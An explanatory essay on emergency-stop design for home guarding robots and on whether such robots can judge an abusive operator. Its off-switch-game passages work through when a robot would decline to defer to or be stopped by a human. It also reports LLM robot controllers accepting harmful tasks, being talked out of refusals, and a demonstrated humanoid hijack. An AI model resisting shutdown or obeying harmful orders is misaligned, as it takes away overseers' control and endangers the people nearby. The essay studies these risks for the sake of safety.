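Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function, such as an emergency stop, from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. The grade depends mainly on the chance per hour of a dangerous failure, one that would prevent the stop from working. At level e this chance must be below 1 in 10 million. The grade also depends on whether the function has a backup, how many of its own faults it detects, and whether one cause could disable both the main part and the backup.

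The designer first works out the required level from how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are near it, and whether they could get out of its way. A humanoid guard that could cripple someone, is near people all day and can corner them in a hallway would probably need level e. A camera on wheels that can only bruise an ankle might need level b.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives figures for an ordinary factory emergency stop, which a Siemens example puts at level e. The stop button has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller with its input and output modules 5.0, and the pair of switches that cut the motor power 1.45. The total is about 7.4, or one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous use. If a million households each had such a stop in continuous use, about 64 stops would fail dangerously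 in a year.

The failure rates of the parts add up, so one weak part can make the whole stop unreliable. If a maker put a program that failed once in 1,000 hours between the button and the switches, the stop would fail about that often, however good the switches were.

### How Spot handles silence

Boston Dynamics documents its stop system for Spot in unusual detail. Spot is an expensive professional machine, but a home robot could use the same mechanism. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop that relies on *endpoints*, which are programs outside the robot, for instance on an operator's tablet. It works in four steps:

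1. Somebody sends the robot a configuration that fixes how many endpoints there will be and how long each may stay silent.
2. Each endpoint registers with the robot.
3. Each endpoint checks in repeatedly. The robot's reply contains a number, and the endpoint's next message must return that number with every binary digit flipped.
4. The motors can have power only while every endpoint has checked in within its time limit and none has asked for a stop.

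Any one endpoint can stop the robot, either by telling it to stop or by failing to respond. If the tablet crashes or its battery dies, the robot stops even if nobody has noticed the problem. The flipped number shows that the endpoint is responding rather than repeating an old message. It doesn't prove who sent the reply, because anyone can flip the digits, and Spot handles authentication separately.

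An endpoint can request either of two stops. CUT removes motor power at once, like a category 0 stop. SETTLE_THEN_CUT has the robot try to stop and sit before cutting motor power, like a category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to use SETTLE_THEN_CUT where possible.

The time limit determines how far the robot can travel after it loses contact. At 1 metre per second, a limit of two seconds allows two metres, and a limit of 30 seconds allows 30 metres, enough to cross most of a house. A very short limit, however, would stop the robot at every brief Wi-Fi interruption. Spot allows a limit of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for one special kind of endpoint whose messages the firmware verifies, but a limit that long would not protect anyone.

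Up to software version 3.2, Spot wouldn't power its motors unless somebody had set up this service with exactly one firmware-checked endpoint. Since version 3.3, the robot can run without the service. That probably makes sense for a machine that inspects places with poor reception, and any hardware stop still blocks motor power. But if somebody forgets to set up the service, the robot can now move with nobody checking in. The older rule would be better for a home, where no engineer reviews the settings.

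Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes the timed policies that newer versions use to handle lost contact. In its example, a robot that has been out of contact for 10 seconds records an event. After 15 seconds it starts to return along its route, after 25 it shuts off its motors, and after 60 it turns itself off. Developers can choose other actions and times, including a controlled stop before the motors lose power.

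A guarding robot could use most of this sequence, but it shouldn't turn itself off, because a burglar could then unplug the router and wait a minute for the camera to stop recording. It also shouldn't let just any program change the sequence. Spot's client programs can add or remove policies at any time, and Spot removes some automatically when another client takes control. In a home, that could let the AI controller or an abusive operator switch off the response to lost contact, so the maker should store that response where neither can change it.

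### When the home network fails

A robot that carries parcels can simply stop when it loses contact, but the choice is harder for a guarding robot. If it stops whenever the network fails, a burglar with a radio jammer can disable it from the garden, but if it keeps operating, it may continue to follow someone whose wireless stop button has lost its connection.

A maker can avoid part of this dilemma by treating the internet and the local radio link separately. If only the internet fails, the robot can go on patrolling because the stop buttons still work. It should halt if it loses the radio link to the buttons. A burglar could then no longer stop the patrol by cutting the internet cable outside, but could still stop it by jamming the radio link.

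However, an intruder with a jammer gains fairly little by stopping the patrol. If anyone may halt the robot, he could have stopped it anyway by pressing a button or shouting. Jamming mainly lets him stop it before he comes in and keeps it from calling for help. The robot can still sound a siren and record to its own memory without a network. A mobile connection would help if he cut the cable, but he could jam that too.

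The company that receives the alarms could also use Spot's check-in in reverse, treating silence from the house as a warning. If a household's connection drops once a week and a burglar jams it once in 50 years, the company will see 2,600 harmless silences for every jamming. Silence alone therefore justifies calling the owner but not the police. Silence that begins just after the robot has reported a stranger is much stronger evidence of jamming.

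*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) separates withdrawing a robot's authority from stopping it physically. A robot moving a patient from bed to wheelchair shouldn't freeze halfway, so it first brings the patient to a supported position. Eide and Holt also warn that false signals to a monitoring system can force dangerous stops, which is what a jammer does. Their framework is a proposal without experiments, but the distinction is useful for guarding robots. One that loses its network while crossing the stairs should immediately lose its authority to approach or follow anyone, but might still be allowed to finish getting off the stairs.

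### A humanoid whose safe state is standing up

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study from August 2026, addresses the danger a walking humanoid poses without power. Safety standards generally assume that a machine without power is harmless. Most existing robot standards also assume that the machine is fixed in place or stable by itself, according to the IEEE humanoid study group's report (2025).

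The Siemens researchers had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry a small cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A conveyor enclosed part of the space, and a light curtain covered the open side. When somebody broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sent it a stop command by radio. Software on the robot then signalled the balancing program to bring the robot to a standstill on its feet. The robot is designed to stay there until a person has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop on a screen.

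The researchers then broke the connection in four ways, three times each: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a network cable and stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes in 12 trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, by the formula used earlier for spoken stops.

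Established methods could in principle assign a performance level to everything outside the robot, but not to the robot itself, because its onboard computer isn't safety-rated and nobody has determined how often its balancing program fails dangerously. The researchers therefore don't claim a rating for the complete system. They also left measuring unnecessary stops and stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

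Their analysis shows that a faster stop isn't always safer, because a robot that brakes too sharply can knock itself off balance. If the order arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Stopping took between 0.3 and 1 second, most of the total response time of about 1.1 seconds.

A robot can estimate whether it can still stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated emergency stops at many points in a robot's movements and trained a neural network to predict which would succeed. If the predicted chance of success gets too low, the robot stops before it enters a position from which it can't stop safely.

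In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) use such predictions to choose between stopping upright and falling in a controlled way. They started a simulated G1 in 179,650 positions taken from recordings of human movement and ordered it to stop, which it did successfully 96.4% of the time. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, but stopping became much less dependable between 2 and 3. A home guard has no good reason to run, so limiting it to walking pace would avoid the speeds at which stopping is least dependable.

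Long and colleagues' predictor approves a stop only when it is confident. It approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures describe the same trials, they imply that it rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, and chose a fall instead. This caution may suit an empty factory floor but could be dangerous in a home, because the predictor takes in only the robot's own posture and movement and can't detect a child standing where the robot will land.

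ISO's committee draft ISO/CD 25785-1 covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels if they could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028.

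### Stopping late commands from restarting the robot

A robot can stop correctly and then start again because of an earlier order from a person or program. AI controllers make this more likely because they are slow. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *NAVGPT-3* that a language model directing a robot took 3 to 19 seconds to make each decision. If a guest presses stop while the model is still deciding, the model's order to follow her could arrive many seconds after the robot has halted.

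A latching stop blocks the late order for as long as it is in force. But the order may still be waiting in a queue when the operator resets the stop. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by giving each permission to move a version number. Every movement command carries the number under which the controller issued it, and a filter just before the motors passes the command only if

- no stop is in force,
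- the operation that issued the command currently has permission to move, and
- the command's number matches the current one.

Suppose the current number is 7 when the model starts planning. The guest presses stop, which sets the stop flag and raises the number to 8. The model's order arrives marked 7, so the filter discards it. When the operator resets the stop the next morning, the old order still can't move the robot because it is marked 7. The controller has to look at the scene again and get a new permission.

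Zhou and colleagues tested their system on a Unitree Go2 robot dog, with a laser sensor that detected obstacles and triggered the stops. They compared systems in which the language model and the movement policy took turns with systems in which both ran at once. They also compared acting on a hazard at the next regular control step with withdrawing permission immediately:

| System | Missed stops | 95% of halts took no longer than | Trials in which the robot accepted a late command |
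|---|---|---|---|
| Models take turns, hazard waits | 7 of 30 | 1.84 s | 8 of 30 |
| Models take turns, hazard acts at once | 2 of 30 | 0.42 s | 3 of 30 |
| Models run together, hazard waits | 5 of 30 | 1.31 s | 6 of 30 |
| Models run together, hazard acts at once | 0 of 30 | 0.18 s | 1 of 30 |

The researchers counted a halt only when a separate measurement showed that the robot's speed had stayed below a set threshold, not when the software accepted the stop order. Other testers should do the same. The best system missed no stops in 30 trials, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. One late command also got through a filter meant to reject all late commands, and a maker would need to find the cause before selling a guarding robot that used this method.

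The robot also has to remember the number when it loses power, because if the count restarted at 1 after every reboot, an old command could eventually match it again. The numbers protect only against delayed commands. An attacker who controls the software that issues permissions can still put a valid number on any command.

### A hijacked humanoid

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), a report for the news outlet Yicai, describes a demonstration of this danger in which Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of the reporter. After about a minute, a light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its handheld controller. It then rushed at the reporter on Qu's command, swinging its fist.

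This was one staged demonstration by a firm that sells security services, so it is not evidence of how often criminals do the same. Unitree had set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Still, the demonstration shows that a person holding the official controller may be unable to stop the robot when it becomes dangerous, because the attack that makes the robot move can also disable the controller. A stop button in a phone app would have the same weakness if it depended on the software that the attacker had taken over.

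### What a hardware stop must cut

To work on a hijacked robot, the emergency stop must not depend on any of the robot's software. The button should operate a switch between the battery and the motors that none of the robot's computers can control. The camera, the alarm and the phone link need a separate power supply so that they keep working after the stop. An attacker might then still be able to watch through the camera, so the household also needs a separate way to turn the camera off.

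On a wheeled robot, the switch can cut all motor power immediately and let the spring brake close. On a robot with legs, an immediate cut causes a fall, so the maker could add a delay. Pressing the button signals the control software to sit the robot down and also starts an electronic timer that the software can't read or change. When the timer runs out, it cuts the power whatever the robot is doing. According to Schneider Electric's manual, the controlled part of a category 1 stop isn't safety-relevant, so the protection has to come from the power cut at the end.

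The length of the delay is a compromise, because a healthy humanoid might need two or three seconds to get down, and a hijacked one can use the same time to attack. At 1.5 metres per second, a hijacked robot covers three metres in two seconds. It then falls over, which is bad but better than letting it carry on. A four-legged robot can sit down sooner and has less far to fall, so its timer can be shorter. This is a good reason to prefer four-legged guarding robots to two-legged ones, and wheeled robots to both.

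The arms of a humanoid should lose power immediately, because they can hit or hold somebody. They should then go slack, so that a person being held can pull free. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint of the company's industrial arms brakes as fast as possible. If a home robot did this while holding someone by the wrist, the braked joints would keep holding. Slack arms drop whatever they are carrying, and they may upset the robot's balance while it is still on its feet. They also can't hold the standing posture that Sun and colleagues chose as the safe end of a stop, which has both arms raised. A maker would have to test whether the robot can still sit down with its arms hanging loose.

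### Reaching the button on a moving robot

A button on the robot's body is always nearby when the robot is hurting someone, but it can be hard to reach. On a robot dog, a person has to bend down to the legs to press it. On a humanoid, a person pinned against a wall can't reach a button on the robot's back, and a person lying on the floor can't reach one on its chest, so a humanoid needs several buttons, including one near its feet. A bar or strip around the body would be easier to find in the dark than a button, and a person could hit it with an elbow or a foot.

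Anyone who has to touch the robot is already too close for comfort. Factories calculate how far away a protective sensor has to detect people from the time that the machine takes to stop. The usual formula assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If a home humanoid needed the 1.1 seconds from the Siemens study and was itself approaching at 1 metre per second, it would have to start stopping when the person was at least

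(1.6 + 1.0) × 1.1 ≈ 2.9 metres

away, before adding the distance it covers while braking. Many hallways are shorter than that. In a small house, a humanoid would have to move much more slowly or keep out of the hallway when people are about.

Red buttons on the walls beside light switches, where guests could find them, would let people stop the robot from a distance. Each button could check in with the robot, as Spot's endpoints do, so that the robot would halt if a button were jammed or broken. The button's message should trigger the hardware timer directly, through a receiver separate from the main computer. Otherwise a hijacked robot might not respond to the button, just as the Unitree did not respond to its controller.

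Wall buttons also need batteries. If a household has ten buttons and each battery lasts two years, one will run flat about every ten weeks, and each flat battery would stop the robot. The buttons should warn people well before their batteries run out, or run on the house wiring with a battery as backup. Otherwise the family will soon want a setting that lets the robot ignore buttons that have stopped responding, and a robot with that setting can't be trusted to stop.

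## Whether a robot can judge that its operator is the danger

A recognised operator may use the robot to harm someone he lives with, and even a perfect stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. Fixed rules can forbid orders the maker has foreseen, such as to block somebody's way out, but many harmful orders look ordinary. For example, a man might tell his humanoid guard to fetch the car keys. This is nearly always harmless, but if his wife is upstairs packing to leave him, it could trap her in the house. Some researchers therefore want robots to judge orders for themselves and refuse the harmful ones.

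### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order:

1. The robot knows how to do it.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. The speaker's role obliges the robot to obey.
5. Obeying breaks no ethical or social rule.

Briggs and Scheutz's fourth condition, authority, lets a maker reserve some orders for an administrator, much as a guarding robot would reserve disarming for operators. Only the fifth condition lets the robot refuse someone who has that authority. Under it, the robot may decline any action that could harm anyone, which would include the operator's wife.

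The robot needs a separate rule for each way an action can cause harm. For their demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz wrote a rule about walking off an edge. A person told a small Nao humanoid to walk forward, and it refused because its sonar found no surface ahead. When the person repeated the order, it answered that this was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you", and the robot agreed and walked forward.

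The promise alone changed the robot's answer. A violent husband could offer a similar reassurance, such as that his wife has been drinking and shouldn't drive. Sometimes this would be true and taking the keys would be right, but the five conditions don't help the robot tell when. Briggs and Scheutz call their system a proof of concept and say it needs broader tests.

### What a guide dog can see

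A guide dog will refuse to step into the road if a car is coming, even when its handler orders it forward. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) uses this as the model for robots that sometimes override people. She describes five steps. The robot keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, then infers how the handler plans to get it. It checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goal. If so, the robot can suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order.

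This goes further than checking one order at a time. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot can safely take the next turn, but it predicts that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, so it proposes a different route. To refuse to fetch the car keys, a guarding robot would similarly have to connect the keys with the bag upstairs and infer what the husband meant to do.

Recognising that its operator is the danger would be much harder for a guarding robot than refusing an unsafe order is for a guide dog. A guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car is protecting the person who gave the order, who doesn't want to be hit either, and the dog can see the car. The robot would have to protect someone else from its operator, and the danger would lie in the operator's intentions, which a camera can't see.

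Mirsky assumes for now that the human and the robot share the same objectives, and recommends starting with cooperative uses such as guide robots before trying harder ones such as law enforcement. Judging whether a husband is about to attack his wife is much closer to law enforcement than to guiding.

She also warns that people could exploit a robot's ability to disobey, and suggests a second layer of safeguards against this. In a home, an abuser could tell the robot that his wife is unstable and dangerous. If the robot accepted this claim, it might start refusing her orders.

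### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses mathematically when a robot should leave a decision to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

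Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know which value is correct, but a perfect judge does:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

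Deferring is best because the human allows the good action and blocks the harmful one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or harmful.

Real people make mistakes. If the judge errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or harmful, deferring is worth

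0.6(1 − *e*) × 1 + 0.4*e* × (−2) = 0.6 − 1.4*e*

The value of deferring falls below 0 once *e* exceeds about 0.43, and the robot should then switch itself off instead of asking. A judge who tossed a coin would have an *e* of 0.5, which makes deferring worth −0.1.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot has less reason to accept being switched off if it is very sure what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it should be doing and the toddler doesn't. However, a robot that is too unsure will ask so often that it isn't much use.

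### When the judge is malicious

A malicious judge is worse than a random one. If he always allows the harmful action and blocks the good one, then *e* is 1 and deferring is worth −0.8, which is worse than acting without asking anyone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general form of this result for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is

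Δ = *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*

Here *R* is how much more likely the human becomes, on average, to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. *R* is positive for a sensible person but negative for someone who prefers harmful actions. In the second case Δ is also negative, so the robot should never defer to that person.

In the off-switch game, an action's value means its value to the human at the switch. By that measure, a husband who wants his wife trapped isn't making a mistake, so a robot built only to serve him should defer to him completely. He counts as a bad judge only if the maker has programmed the robot to weigh his wife's interests too. The original game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work.

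*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also assumes that there is just one human and that the robot's only aim is to satisfy that human's preferences. It finds that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot, which makes sense under that assumption, but an abuser whose robot also protects his wife has plenty of reason to lie.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability *m* to its operator being malicious, and that an operator who isn't malicious judges perfectly. The expected value of deferring is then 0.6(1 − *m*) − 0.8*m*, or 0.6 − 1.4*m*. The robot should therefore defer unless *m* is at least about 43%, and few operators would seem that likely to be malicious.

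But if the harmful outcome is worth −50 instead of −2, the value of deferring becomes 0.6 − 20.6*m*, and the limit drops to about 3%. A maker cannot know which customers are violent, so if more than about 3 in 100 would misuse an action this dangerous, it should set a fixed rule that denies the action to every operator.

### Doubting an order to act and doubting an order to stop

If the robot doubts an order to act, it can safely do nothing, which is worth 0 in the example. Even if it is wrong about the operator, it loses at most the +1 that the action might have brought. If it doubts an order to stop and carries on, it is acting on its own judgement, which is worth −0.2 on average and −2 at worst, so refusing is safe only if the robot is right about its own action.

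In theory, a robot should ignore a stop order if it is confident that its action is good and that the human is unreliable, as the car does with the toddler. A guarding robot rarely has grounds for that confidence, since under the earlier assumptions only about 1 in 3,700 of its stranger alerts would be for a burglar. Stopping is also less dangerous for a guarding robot than for a car in moving traffic, because a robot standing still in a hallway is usually safe.

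Disarming needs different treatment from halting, because the robot can refuse to disarm without continuing to move. If it judged that the operator might be the danger, it could halt at once but leave its camera and alarms on. If that judgement were wrong, an innocent family would lose some privacy and perhaps some sleep.

### Learning what an abuser wants

A robot could also learn from past orders which new ones to question. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates what a person wants from their orders and acts on that estimate. They prove that when people sometimes give poor orders, the best estimating robot does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. For example, if a tired owner sent the robot to the back door when the noise came from the front, a robot that had learned his habits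 could check the front.

The advantage depends on whether the robot's model includes what matters to people. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which ten features determined how good each action was. A robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. A guarding robot whose model included doors and strangers but not dementia might refuse an order to keep the front door locked at night so that a grandfather with dementia can't wander off.

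They suggest that the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one on the evidence of that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, its understanding of what people want is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Milli and colleagues' advice suits a robot with a confused owner but not one with a cruel owner. They assume that the human and the robot want the same outcome, so a bad order can only be a mistake. A husband who orders the robot to follow his wife every evening isn't making a mistake. A robot that learned from his orders would treat following her as valuable and get better at it.

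### Detecting violence and distress

A robot could look and listen for violence itself instead of guessing at intentions. In *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 1,203 home-camera clips from public sources such as YouTube. The models had to detect whether each clip showed anything abnormal, which included elder abuse and distress signals but also falls and bears in the garden.

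| Model and instructions | Abnormal clips flagged | Normal clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, simple question | 26% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, simple question | 55% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple question | 81% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step-by-step instructions and three examples | 66% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Zhao and colleagues report and the share of clips that were normal (about 46%). The final row had the highest accuracy of the four, 76%.

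If a robot with that performance judged 50 ordinary scenes a day in a home where one resident attacks another once a month, it would raise about 176 false alarms a month and detect two in three attacks. About 1 in 270 of its alarms would be real.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. If a newer model caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary scenes, about 1 alarm in 17 would be real in the same violent home. In a home with one attack in ten years, about 1 alarm in 1,900 would be real. Most homes are more like the second, so most alarms that identified the operator as the danger would be false.

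Looking for many kinds of trouble adds to the false alarms. *VESSI* (2026) tested vision-language models on surveillance footage of crimes and used 50 normal videos as a check, asking about each of 13 crimes separately. If a model wrongly answered yes to 1% of such questions, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

of normal videos. *VESSI* does note that some of the frames the models wrongly flagged might still deserve a look.

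Sound can reach a robot in the dark or from the next room. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone system that listens for screams all day. Its false-alarm rate of about 1% amounts to roughly 15 minutes of false alarms every 24 hours. False alarms often come in bursts, and after the software took account of this, volunteers' phones sent a false alert every three to four hours. The alerts went to friends, but six to eight a day would be far too many for the police, and a house full of children might produce more.

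Correctly detecting violence still doesn't identify the attacker. If a camera shows a woman hitting a man, she may be doing it because he won't let her out of the room. Some of the worst orders, like the order to fetch the keys, involve no violence that a camera or microphone could detect.

Measuring how well any system recognises abuse will be hard. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) describes software meant to detect a partner going through someone's phone. In a controlled study, the best of four models put behaviour into the right one of five broad categories 67% of the time. The researchers warn that such a study can't reproduce fear, coercion or malicious intent, and that collecting evidence from real cases is ethically risky. A robot maker would face the same problem, and a high score in tests with actors would be weak evidence of how its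 product would behave in a violent home.

### Harmful orders that AI models accept

An AI controller may not refuse every plainly harmful order. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* reports that, of the 31 harmful tasks described earlier, HuggingChat marked 10 as acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. The researchers ran each task only once per model, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much.

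The chatbots' responses depended heavily on how the task was worded. All four rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an order to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. An abusive operator will describe the task without labelling it as abuse.

The same researchers also found prejudice in how language models judge danger. They had two models complete a sentence in which a security patrol officer rates a person's risk as low, medium or high. For Black, Arab and Palestinian people, among others, Mistral 7B gave "high" a probability of at least 50%, while it rated British and European people among the least risky. A robot deciding which of two partners was the threat could make the same kind of error. These models are old and current ones may do better, but a maker should test for this before letting a model judge anyone in the house.

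Later tests put AI models in charge of simulated household robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of them. In SafeAgentBench (2024), the robots' controllers rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE (2025), even models that were good at perceiving a scene rejected almost none. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that adding separate safety modules to a controller based on GPT-4o made it reject far more of the hazardous tasks in SafeAgentBench. That is encouraging, but SafeAgentBench tests physical hazards, which are easier to recognise than an operator's motives.

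*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes scenes with harmful intent. The most common correct response is to carry out the task with restrictions, which suggests that a robot that could only obey or refuse would often be wrong. The scenes were also hard to label. Human experts and GPT-6 Astra agreed that 91% of the original labels were correct, and experts had to review the rest. A robot guarding a home would have only a few seconds to decide and nobody to check its judgement.

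A robot's refusal may also not last. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports that people can persuade AI-controlled robots with ordinary language, and an operator who lives with the robot can keep trying for as long as he likes.

### What each response costs when the robot is wrong

A robot that suspects its operator could refuse his order, call for help or physically intervene. It can be wrong about him in two ways:

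| Response | The robot suspects an innocent operator | The robot trusts a dangerous operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to act | He usually has to do the job himself | The robot helps him do harm |
| Call for help | Strangers may watch private video, or police may come to the door | Nobody comes unless a resident calls |
| Intervene physically | The robot may injure him | The attack continues as if there were no robot |

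If 1 alarm in 270 is real, a response is worthwhile only if it does at least about 270 times as much good in a real attack as harm in a false alarm.

Refusing to act can plausibly meet that standard. If the robot wrongly refuses to fetch the keys, the owner can get them from the hall table. A violent husband can do the same, so the benefit is modest, but at least the robot isn't helping him. Some wrong refusals do much more harm. A disabled operator may depend on the robot to bring her inhaler, and shouldn't have to convince it that she means well. The maker should therefore let the robot refuse only a narrow set of orders, mainly those directed at another person. Barez argues for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, and the ban on blocking people's way out should be one of them, so that nobody can argue the robot out of it.

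Calling for help does more good in a real attack, but the false alarms are harder to tolerate. A robot that called the police directly would make about six false calls a day, using up a British household's allowance of three on the first day. If a human reviewed the clips first, most of these calls would never reach the police, but a stranger would see several scenes of the family's private life every day. It would be better for the robot to call when a resident presses the emergency button that no operator can disable, because she knows whether she is in danger. When the robot itself detects a possible attack, it could still save a copy of the video outside the house, where the operator can't delete it. Calling for help unasked would make sense only with much stronger evidence, such as a scream, a blow on camera and a resident who has stopped moving.

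Physical intervention fails by a wide margin because the robot would seize somebody by mistake roughly 270 times for every real attack. It would also have to choose which of two fighting people to restrain. If it chose wrongly, it would hold the victim still while the attacker kept hitting her, which is worse than having no robot. Mirsky, who wants robots to disobey more often, still says that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions.
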